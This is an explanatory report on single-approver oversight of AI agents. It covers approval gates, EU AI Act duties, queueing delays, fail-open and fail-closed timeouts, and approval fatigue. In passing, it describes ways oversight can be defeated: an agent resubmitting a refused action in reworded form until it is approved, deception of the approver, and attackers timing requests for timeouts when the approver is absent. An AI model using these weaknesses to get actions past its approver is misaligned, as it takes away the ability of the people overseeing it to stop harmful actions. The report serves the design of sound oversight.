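# Single-approver oversight of AI agents: bottleneck, failure point and alternatives

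## What a single-approver design is and why organisations choose it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, editing records or making payments. Many organisations let agents take some of these actions freely and require human permission for the rest. In a single-approver design, every request for permission goes to the same person, the approver, who may be a team leader, a finance manager or the engineer on duty. Nobody else reviews the requests or has to agree before an action goes ahead.

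The usual reason for requiring permission is that testing cannot cover everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take. They add that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford. Organisations therefore have to judge some actions while the agent is running.

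### One request from proposal to execution

A company might use AI agents to handle supplier invoices. An agent reads an invoice for €4,800, matches it to an order and concludes that the company should pay. The language model at the core of the agent cannot move money itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool (here the payment system) and gives the amount, payee and account number. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then works out its next step.

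An approval gate interrupts this sequence: the software holds an action until someone or something permits it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with three stages. The software first checks the action against deny rules, which always block certain actions. It then checks allow rules, which let low-risk actions through without human review. If neither set of rules settles the matter, the action goes to a human. The sorting depends on whether anyone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Looking up a supplier's address carries little risk on either count, while money sent to the wrong bank account may be impossible to recover.

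Passing a proposed action to a person is called escalation. In the invoice case, the approver gets a notification with the payee, the amount and perhaps the agent's explanation. If the approver accepts, the software runs the tool call and the payment is sent. If the approver refuses, the software reports the refusal to the agent, which may drop the task, ask for guidance or propose something else.

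The approver reviews only the actions the gate sends on. If an allow rule mistakenly lets a harmful action through, the approver never sees it, so even a perfect approver cannot stop it.

### How it differs from other kinds of oversight

Someone who asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and okays its commands along the way is also approving actions. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such products blur the line between user and overseer. But this user wrote the request, knows what they want and is following one task. An organisation's lone approver often handles requests from agents that colleagues set to work, about tasks the approver did not assign and may be hearing of for the first time.

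A gate holds a risky action until someone approves or rejects it, while an emergency stop lets actions go ahead unless someone notices trouble and presses it. Review after the fact, such as reading logs or checking finished work, can correct a mistake or prevent the next one, but it comes too late for an irreversible action.

People who work with agents every day combine several of these. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it, and reviewing the result. An organisation that relies only on an approval click leaves out much of this. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the study covers people supervising agents in their own work,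 so the findings may apply less well to dedicated approvers.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, place the approver on a scale of five roles that a user can take towards an agent:

| Level | Role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
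| 3 | Consultant | Leaves the work to the agent, but gives it feedback, preferences and direction |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone: a failure, a missing password, a consequential action that needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The agent's autonomy rises with each level, and an approver is one level away from having no say in individual actions. The scale fits a single-approver design imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issued the original request, but a lone approver is often someone else. They also consider approver-level agents ideal for work with many lower-stakes decisions, where errors carry no significant risk. But a lone approver tends to receive the payments and deletions that looked too risky to automate. They caution that if an agent needs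 only a simple approval before it can earn money for itself, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

### The case for one named person

The strongest argument for a single approver is clear responsibility. When many people contribute to a system, it becomes hard to say who should answer for a failure. The scholar Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts her example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals. With a named approver, one person is on record as having approved each action. Aviation has long used the same principle. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final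 authority over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld it.

A single approver also applies one standard, whereas two may disagree about whether a payment to a new supplier needs a phone call first, and colleagues soon learn which of them is easier to get past. A single approver sees every request and may notice that several small payments add up to a large one. The arrangement is cheap, since the organisation trains and pays one person, and fast, since requests don't wait for a second opinion. These advantages are plausible, but the case for them rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

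An organisation gets most of these benefits even if the approver never stops anything. Somebody who approves every request within two seconds is cheap, fast, perfectly consistent and easy to identify afterwards as the person who approved it. Anyone arguing for the design therefore also needs to show that approval protects people.

### Five premises

That argument concerns dangerous requests, meaning requests that a careful and informed approver would refuse. One person's approval protects against them if the approver:

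1. answers in time;
2. pays attention to the request;
3. understands what the action would do;
4. does not fall for a deception, whether it comes from the agent or from an outsider;
5. is free to refuse.

All five have to hold for the same request. An expert who is asleep cannot stop a harmful action, and neither can an attentive approver who cannot read the command on the screen.

The list is a practical version of a more general account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which names four conditions for a human overseer to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. Self-control means being able to choose that action and carry it out, which includes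 staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Answering in time and being free to refuse both fall under causal power, attention falls under self-control, and understanding and resistance to deception fall under epistemic access.

The five premises implicitly assume that the approver means well. That is a large assumption in a single-approver design, because nobody else checks a corrupt approver's decisions before they reach the payment system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of oversight interfaces that builds on the same four conditions, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

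The first four premises are evaluated in turn in later sections. This section covers freedom to refuse because it depends mostly on how the organisation sets up the job.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference. Their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The problem can be less obvious when an approver has a working "refuse" button but cannot stop an action for long, because the agent resubmits it in slightly different words until it is approved or a manager routinely reverses refusals.

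Pressure can have the same effect without anyone overruling the approver. Elish describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. Plant managers had decided against shutting the reactor down over a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and a management culture of treating regulation as empty bureaucracy may have kept worried operators from acting. An approver in an office faces milder pressure, because every refusal holds up a colleague's work, while approving a request pleases someone, at least until something goes wrong. An organisation can check for overruling and pressure by finding out whether the last few refused actions stayed blocked and whether the approver suffered for refusing them. This check is inconclusive if the approver hasn't refused anything.

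### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law writes some of these premises down. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, a class that depends on what a system is for. Article 14, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

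- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* text, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it may present a risk as the Act defines one, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The power to override in Article 14 and the word "authority" in Article 26 come close to a legal requirement that the overseer be free to refuse.

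Neither article requires a person to approve each action. Nor does either forbid giving the whole job to one person, except that certain biometric identifications need a two-person check. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, and neither article limits how many decisions one person may take in a day. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks in general offer some guidance on what overseers must be able to do, but little on whether a person can realistically do it at each decision point.

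These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amending law that received final approval on 29 June 2026 postponed them (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as those in Annex I (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

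IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that some teams offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that this is enough. A chart identifies the approver but does not show that they have the time, knowledge or standing to refuse.

### The moral crumple zone

Having a single named approver makes it easy to find someone to blame. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human nearest to an accident in a highly automated system takes the blame, despite having had only limited control over what the system did. Blaming the human protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

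A safety driver is the closest case to a lone approver. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. One person sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. A preliminary report by US accident investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had also been looking down, perhaps at a phone. Within days the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish asks whether the role was reasonable, since research on automation had long found that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency.

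In 2015, Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, which is similar to an approval gate. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator for the critical cooling water. Operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout, and they shut off pumps that they should have left running. Early headlines blamed human error. An approver who sees only the agent's own summary of a request similarly depends on an indirect reading.

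Elish acknowledges that the idea concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, rather than legal liability, and that it does not fit every accident. In the Therac-25 case the blame went to the manufacturer, and Elish thinks it mattered that the press took up the story only after months of inquiry. The operators in these stories did make mistakes, but the cases still show that responsibility can stay with a person after much of the control has gone elsewhere.

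*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, a loan-servicing agent proposes freezing customers' accounts, and a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day approves the freezes. The book argues that oversight is a control and does not shift accountability, so the company is still responsible for the frozen accounts, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed. It presents this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between the party behind an agent and the agent's reviewer. Until one does, an approver has little assurance about who will be blamed.

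The moral side is clearer if Sterz and colleagues are right that an overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. On their account, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and naming someone as approver supplies none of these. An approver who lacks the time or information to judge a request is a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame, so when the design fails to protect, it also loses its main advantage, clear responsibility.

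### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, AI agents pay invoices, change customer records and run commands on servers. They escalate 30 requests an hour to a single approver, or 240 over an eight-hour day. Two of these are dangerous, perhaps a payment to an account number that a fraudster has slipped into an invoice and a command that would delete a live database. The approver needs 90 seconds to review each request properly.

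At 90 seconds each, thirty requests take up 45 minutes of every hour, and the full 240 take six of the eight hours. The job is feasible on paper, but the approver has a lot to do in those 90 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues write that an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions.

The catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that the approver refuses, is the most important measure. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. If two of the 240 requests are dangerous, someone who approves them all is right 99.2 per cent of the time but has a catch rate of zero.

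Leaving lucky refusals aside, the catch rate is the product of five probabilities, one for each premise:

catch rate = P(in time) × P(attentive) × P(understands) × P(not deceived) × P(refuses)

Each probability assumes that the premises before it have held. If all five are 0.9, the catch rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With two dangerous requests a day, about four would get through in a five-day week, on average. Catching 95 per cent would require each premise to hold about 99 times in 100. This arithmetic applies to a gate that lets an action run when no answer comes. If the gate blocks unanswered actions instead, the company loses work when an answer is late, but the delay lets nothing dangerous through.

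## Delay and absence: what happens while the agent waits

The first premise, that the approver answers in time, can fail in two ways. The approver may be at work but have so many requests that each one waits too long. Or the approver may be asleep, on a flight or off sick, so requests get no answer. An overloaded approver needs fewer requests or someone to share them. When the approver is absent, the outcome depends on what the organisation has set the software to do if no answer comes.

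*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

### How a queue builds up

The approver in the worked example takes 90 seconds per request, so can decide 40 an hour, and only 30 arrive. If they arrived exactly two minutes apart, each would be answered in 90 seconds. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some arrive while the approver is still deciding earlier ones.

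Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a short formula for this case. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per hour and μ the average number that the approver can decide per hour. The mean time from request to decision, W, is then

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula follows from two relations between W and L. A new request has on average L others ahead of it, and each takes 1/μ hours to review, so adding the new request's own review gives W = (L + 1)/μ. L also equals λW, because λ requests arrive every hour and each stays for W hours. Substituting λW for L gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to the formula above.

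With μ = 40, the waits are as follows:

| Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review | Share that takes over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 minutes | 3 | 8% |
| 36 | 15 minutes | 9 | 37% |
| 39 | 60 minutes | 39 | 78% |

Going from 36 to 39 requests an hour quadruples the wait. At 40 an hour the queue has no stable length and keeps growing. The wait depends on the gap between μ and λ, which is ten requests an hour in the first row and one in the last. Keeping the wait down to six minutes requires the approver to be idle for a quarter of the day, which a manager who wants to add more agents may mistake for underuse.

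The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that review times vary widely around the 90-second average, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the approver takes requests in order, keeps a steady pace and never leaves the desk. The results are long-run averages, so an approver who starts each morning with an empty list would not reach the 60-minute figure within one shift. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean would drop to just under 4 minutes at 30 requests an hour and to about 31 minutes at 39, but it would still rise steeply near full capacity. The least realistic assumption may be the steady pace, since people can hurry when they see a long list. Hurrying shortens the queue but undermines the second premise, attention.

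Waits are longer when requests arrive in bursts. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which includes 20 detailed case studies of agents in use, reports that some of these agents batch their requests hourly or overnight. If the example's 30 requests all arrive on the hour, the last one waits 45 minutes for its decision and the average wait is about 23 minutes, although the hourly total is the same.

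Breaks have a similar effect. An approver who takes an hour for lunch comes back to 30 requests. The approver can decide 40 an hour but 30 new ones keep arriving, so the backlog takes three hours to clear. A sick day leaves 240 requests, which take three more working days to clear at 80 extra a day. If the agents also ran through the night at the same rate, they would produce 720 requests every 24 hours, more than twice the 320 that one person can decide in an eight-hour shift. A second approver working from the same list would shorten all these waits. A later section covers shared queues and deputies.

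### How long agents wait for people

Direct measurements of approval waits are hard to find. The closest figures come from SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of records from the coding agents Claude and Codex, hosted at the University of Washington. The median gap between the last recorded event in a session and the user's next message is about 86 seconds. One gap in ten is longer than about 15 minutes, one in a hundred longer than about 11 hours, and the longest lasted about 31 days. Roughly 90 per cent of idle time falls in gaps of more than an hour.

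Most of these users were probably reading a response and deciding what to ask next rather than answering a permission request, but their delays are still informative. With a median of 86 seconds, the queue formula would put only one wait in a hundred above about ten minutes. The actual threshold was 11 hours, because of people who had left. For agents that depend on one person, absence may therefore cause far more delay than slow responses do.

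A second set of figures from SyFI TraceLab compares the full duration of each of 338,000 Codex tool calls with the time its command took to run. The difference includes any wait for approval, along with overheads such as starting the command line, so it sets an upper limit on the approval wait. The median difference is 0.16 seconds, and in 99 per cent of calls the difference is at most 10.2 seconds. Nobody can read a request in 0.16 seconds, so no person can have reviewed the individual command in most of these calls.

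Waiting often does little harm. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, only 5 of the 20 detailed cases need a real-time response. The other 15 tolerate longer processing, and 7 of them include human review with relaxed timing. A delay of minutes is acceptable in these cases because the alternative can be days of human work. This finding is about the delays users tolerate in general, and a payment run or a security incident may have a much tighter limit. An organisation can set its own limits by estimating how long each kind of action could wait before the delay did damage.

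### Four rules for an unanswered request

If the time limit passes without an answer, a fail-closed gate blocks the action. This suits most payments, because a supplier can usually wait another day, while money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. Blocking does harm when inaction is the greater danger. For example, an agent might detect an intruder on a server at two in the morning and ask to disconnect the machine. If the approver is asleep and the gate blocks the request, the intruder keeps access until morning.

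A fail-open gate lets the action run if nobody decides within the time limit. With a 15-minute limit and an approver who works through every request in order, 8 per cent of actions would run before anyone had decided on them at 30 requests an hour. At 36 an hour the share would be 37 per cent, which would lower the catch rate from about 60 to about 41 per cent if the other four premises each hold with probability 0.9. Removing expired requests from the list would cut the two shares to about 2 and 5.5 per cent, because the approver would no longer spend time on actions that have already run. An attacker can also exploit a fail-open gate, for example by sending a false invoice on a Friday evening and waiting for the time limit to pass.

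In the worked example, 2 of the 240 requests are dangerous, or 1 in 120. When a request goes unanswered, failing open risks a 1-in-120 chance of the full damage, while failing closed causes a needless delay in the other 119 cases. By this rough calculation, failing open does less harm on average only if an average dangerous action does less than 119 times the damage of an average delay. That may be true of reading a file but will not be true of deleting a live database, which is a reason to set the rule for each kind of action instead of for the whole gate. The calculation also assumes that dangerous requests are no more common when the approver is away, but an attacker who knows the approver's hours can time requests for those absences.

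Holding the request indefinitely ensures that the software never acts without an answer, but the facts may change before the answer arrives. An approver returning from three weeks' leave may approve an invoice that a colleague has already paid by hand, and the company then pays twice. A long hold is safer if the software checks the facts again before it carries out an old approval.

The last rule is to retreat to a safe state, which means the software stops the task and puts the system into a condition that someone chose beforehand, such as the settings in force before the agent began. This works only if that condition is safe at the time. An agent halfway through moving customer records might restore the old database and wipe out the orders placed since the move began. The organisation also has to decide what happens if the approver answers after the retreat has started, a problem that arose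 in the mid-air collision over Überlingen.

### Timeouts and unattended runs in current products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how agent products ask for approval and compares them on six features: what the user approves, how fine-grained the approval is, what triggers it, which responses the user can give, how the product limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. How the product handles unanswered requests is not one of the six features.

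Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its platform, covers delayed approvals. A request from an outside tool for more information typically waits for minutes, while an approval built into a longer workflow can wait for months or years without keeping the agent running. The guide advises developers to set time limits and, when one expires, either reject the request automatically or pass it to someone else. In one sample program, a request for an expense payment expires after seven days, and the workflow stops with an error without making the payment. Another sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24.

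These periods are examples, and a developer can choose others. The escalation step in the sample code only prints a message that the matter is going to a manager. The organisation itself has to find a manager and give that person the power to decide.

Other products reduce the number of questions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs by default in "auto mode", in which a classifier model, instead of the user, judges whether each action is acceptable or potentially harmful. Some runs were getting longer even before this became the default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that the longest 0.1 per cent of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic's article *Running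 auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

Vorwerck describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Under the old default, the first permission request after Zhou went to bed could have held up the work until morning. At the payroll company Gusto, requests for folder access used to stall work across several code collections, but they no longer do. The vendor chose to feature both customers, so their stories are good evidence that people dislike waiting but weaker evidence that unattended runs are safe. Some of the same users still supervise riskier work. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, turns off auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live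 infrastructure, so Kunsman has to be present.

An organisation can also have the agent request approval while the approver is present. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes plan-level approval, in which the user decides once on an outline of the work instead of answering a prompt at every step. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. Someone could approve the plan at five in the afternoon and review the result the next morning. However, approving a plan means judging actions that the agent has not yet worked out in detail, which makes the third premise, understanding, harder to meet.

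### A drug alert that blocked treatment

A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured the harm that a gate that fails closed can do. Strom and colleagues published it in 2010, and Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe it in detail in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned any clinician who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept ordering both.

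Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to this practice or to a new computer alert that blocked the order. A clinician who believed the patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy or enter the one accepted reason, which was preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

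The alert changed what clinicians prescribed. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 57 per cent of the 194 alerts in the new group, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 orders logged in the comparison group that would have set off the alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though a difference between the groups remained at the end.

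Four patients in the alert group, however, did not get treatment they needed on time. The group's alerts involved 52 patients in all. One of the four waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive measure. The other two received warfarin late, by one day and three days. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of them came to harm. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial early. The same board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical.

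Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the reduction in risky prescribing outweighed the delays, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The main measure could not settle this either, because an order that a clinician dropped within ten minutes counted as a success even if the patient needed the drug. A company that judges its approval gate by the number of actions it blocks likewise counts a blocked action as a success even if the action was needed.

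The trial is only partly comparable to the approval of agents' actions. A pharmacist could release a blocked order, much like an approver, but there is no evidence that slow or absent pharmacists caused the delays. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited" except in urgent need, and clinicians may have taken this as a final answer and not called to have the order released. Similarly, an agent that receives a refusal after a timeout may drop a task that a person would have allowed. If the message distinguished "nobody has answered" from "the approver refused", the agent could at least ask again later.

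### One controller at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

Two controllers were on the night shift. About 20 minutes before the collision, one left to rest in a lounge out of earshot, as was usual when traffic was light. Management had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller took over both radar roles and some of a supervisor's duties. An assistant in the room had no authority to control traffic.

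When the two controllers agreed on the break, neither knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance to the airport at Friedrichshafen. To handle it, the remaining controller opened a second workstation and had to move between the two, which used different radio frequencies and radar scales. Technicians working on the equipment that night had put the radar system into a fallback mode that switched off a visual collision warning, and the controller did not know it was off. The main telephone lines were also down and the backup line had a fault, so the controller lost time trying to reach Friedrichshafen.

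Controllers in Karlsruhe, who were responsible for neighbouring airspace, saw the danger. Their warning system sounded about two minutes before the collision, and they tried eleven times to phone Zurich. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the emergency radio frequency. But the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their area, and they could not reach that controller.

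The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after that instruction began, the automatic collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the system but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller thought the problem was solved, turned back to the Airbus, which had already called twice, and missed the Boeing's radio report that it was descending.

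According to BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew acted against the collision avoidance system. The underlying causes were that single-controller nights were tolerated, not all open workstations were kept staffed, and international rules about the avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. A second controller's absence therefore doesn't fully explain the accident, but it did remove a check. One of the two radar roles includes warning the other when crossing aircraft will come too close, and one person was filling both roles. BFU recommended at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with additional staff to cover breaks.

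The controller was handling three aircraft, and two of them needed attention at the same moment, at different desks. Measuring average workload would not have revealed this problem. BFU notes that on a normal quiet night, too little work was a bigger threat to awareness than too much. An approver with few requests waiting can be in the same position if the only two urgent requests of the day arrive together.

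The controller's job differs from an approver's in that aircraft keep flying whether or not anyone gives an instruction, so the situation was fail-open in the terms used here. The collision avoidance system was the automatic fallback, and the controller's late instruction conflicted with it. BFU concluded that the instruction would still have prevented the collision if the avoidance system had not reacted. It recommended that pilots follow the system even against a controller's orders. Designers of approval gates also have to decide which takes priority when an approval arrives after the software has begun to undo the action. As at Karlsruhe, colleagues who notice a dangerous request cannot help if only the approver may stop it.

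### Projects that depend on one or two people

Some absences are permanent. Software engineers use the term "truck factor" for the number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project was in serious trouble. A single-approver design has a truck factor of one for every decision that goes to the approver.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate the number from a project's history. Their program identifies each file's main authors from who created it and who has changed it since. It then removes the person with the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. It was one or two for 65 per cent of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The estimate is sensitive to which files are counted.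 For Homebrew, a tool for installing software, it fell from 250 to 2 when the researchers left out a folder of installation recipes written by many contributors. When asked about the estimates, developers agreed at least in part in 53 per cent of the valid answers.

A larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), examined 1,932 popular projects and found a truck factor of one in 57 per cent and of two in another 25 per cent. In 315 projects, or 16 per cent, all the key developers had stopped contributing for at least a year. New key developers took over 128 of those projects, and in most cases a single newcomer was enough.

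Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them smaller. About 90 per cent had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27 per cent of those attracted a new one. The gap between 16 and 90 per cent suggests that results from well-known projects are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Shorter absences are common too, and Nourry and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break.

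Generative AI may concentrate knowledge further. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated AI use in 24 projects under five scenarios, and the truck factor fell in 86 of 120 estimates. The simulation indicates a possible effect rather than an observed one.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned open-source projects. The main obstacles these developers reported were a lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the project's code. Willing and capable people were available, but the person who could give them access had gone. A company can avoid this by naming a deputy and giving that person working approval rights while the approver is still there to do it. The comparison is imperfect, because an open-source project can survive for months without its lead developer, whereas a payment request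 may have to be approved within hours, and volunteers leave more freely than employees do.

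## Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's scrutiny as requests accumulate. It threatens the second premise, that the approver pays attention. A fatigued approver can still answer every request on time without reading any of them.

People use "approval fatigue" for at least four processes. Habituation is a weakening response to something seen many times. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Decision fatigue is a decline in the quality of decisions after a person has made many of them. The fourth is a reasoned choice to stop reading prompts because reading them seems to take more effort than it is worth. Redesigning the prompt may counter habituation, but it does nothing for an approver who has decided that prompts are not worth reading.

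### Habituation to a familiar prompt

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation as a kind of learning. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it, and their brains automatically compare later warnings with that model. If a new warning seems to match, they give it less attention without deciding to. In an approval queue, a dangerous request usually appears in the same box, with the same two buttons, as the safe requests before it.

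The researchers scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while showing them security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell during the week and recovered only partly between days. In a second, three-week experiment, people installed apps on their phones and heeded the permission warnings less and less. Warnings that changed their appearance, for example with a new colour or a zoom effect, kept much more of their influence.

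Vance and colleagues also summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that resembles an approval queue more closely. People saw the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession, and when its text changed, only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

*The Fog of Warnings*, which combines two field experiments with a brain-imaging experiment, reports that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. An approver who gets chat and calendar alerts all day may therefore be partly habituated to approval requests before the first one arrives.

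### Rare dangers are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites this result and later studies that found the same pattern with baggage scans, medical images and driving hazards. In the worked example, 2 of 240 requests (0.8 per cent) are dangerous, which is close to Wolfe's 1 per cent condition.

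Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second reading was a laboratory study, which may have made them more alert, though one would also expect people to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

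People are also more likely to miss the kinds of target that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. In the worked example, a type of fraud that turns up once a week makes up 0.08 per cent of requests. An approver might become good at spotting altered account numbers and still miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

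Researchers have had trouble reducing the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review failed attempts, including making people wait before responding and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. They instead scattered extra displays with known targets through the task and told people afterwards where each target was. This improved detection of the real targets, apparently because people came to expect targets more often, but the benefit depended on how often people had seen a planted target of the same kind.

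A company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests in the approver's queue in the same way. Ten a day would raise the share of requests that the approver should refuse from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent and would take 15 minutes to review. If they all imitated invoice fraud, however, they might do little to help the approver detect destructive server commands. The laboratory results are also only a rough guide, because Becker's participants were students looking for letters among similar letters, while an approver reads a short text in which the danger may be obvious or may be impossible to see however long they look.

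### When skipping is a decision

Unlike habituation, decision fatigue should affect even an approver whose requests are all different. A rest or a shorter queue might help, but changing the colour of the prompt would not help much. In a long queue, repetition and the number of decisions grow together, so the two effects are hard to tell apart, and none of the agent studies below separates them.

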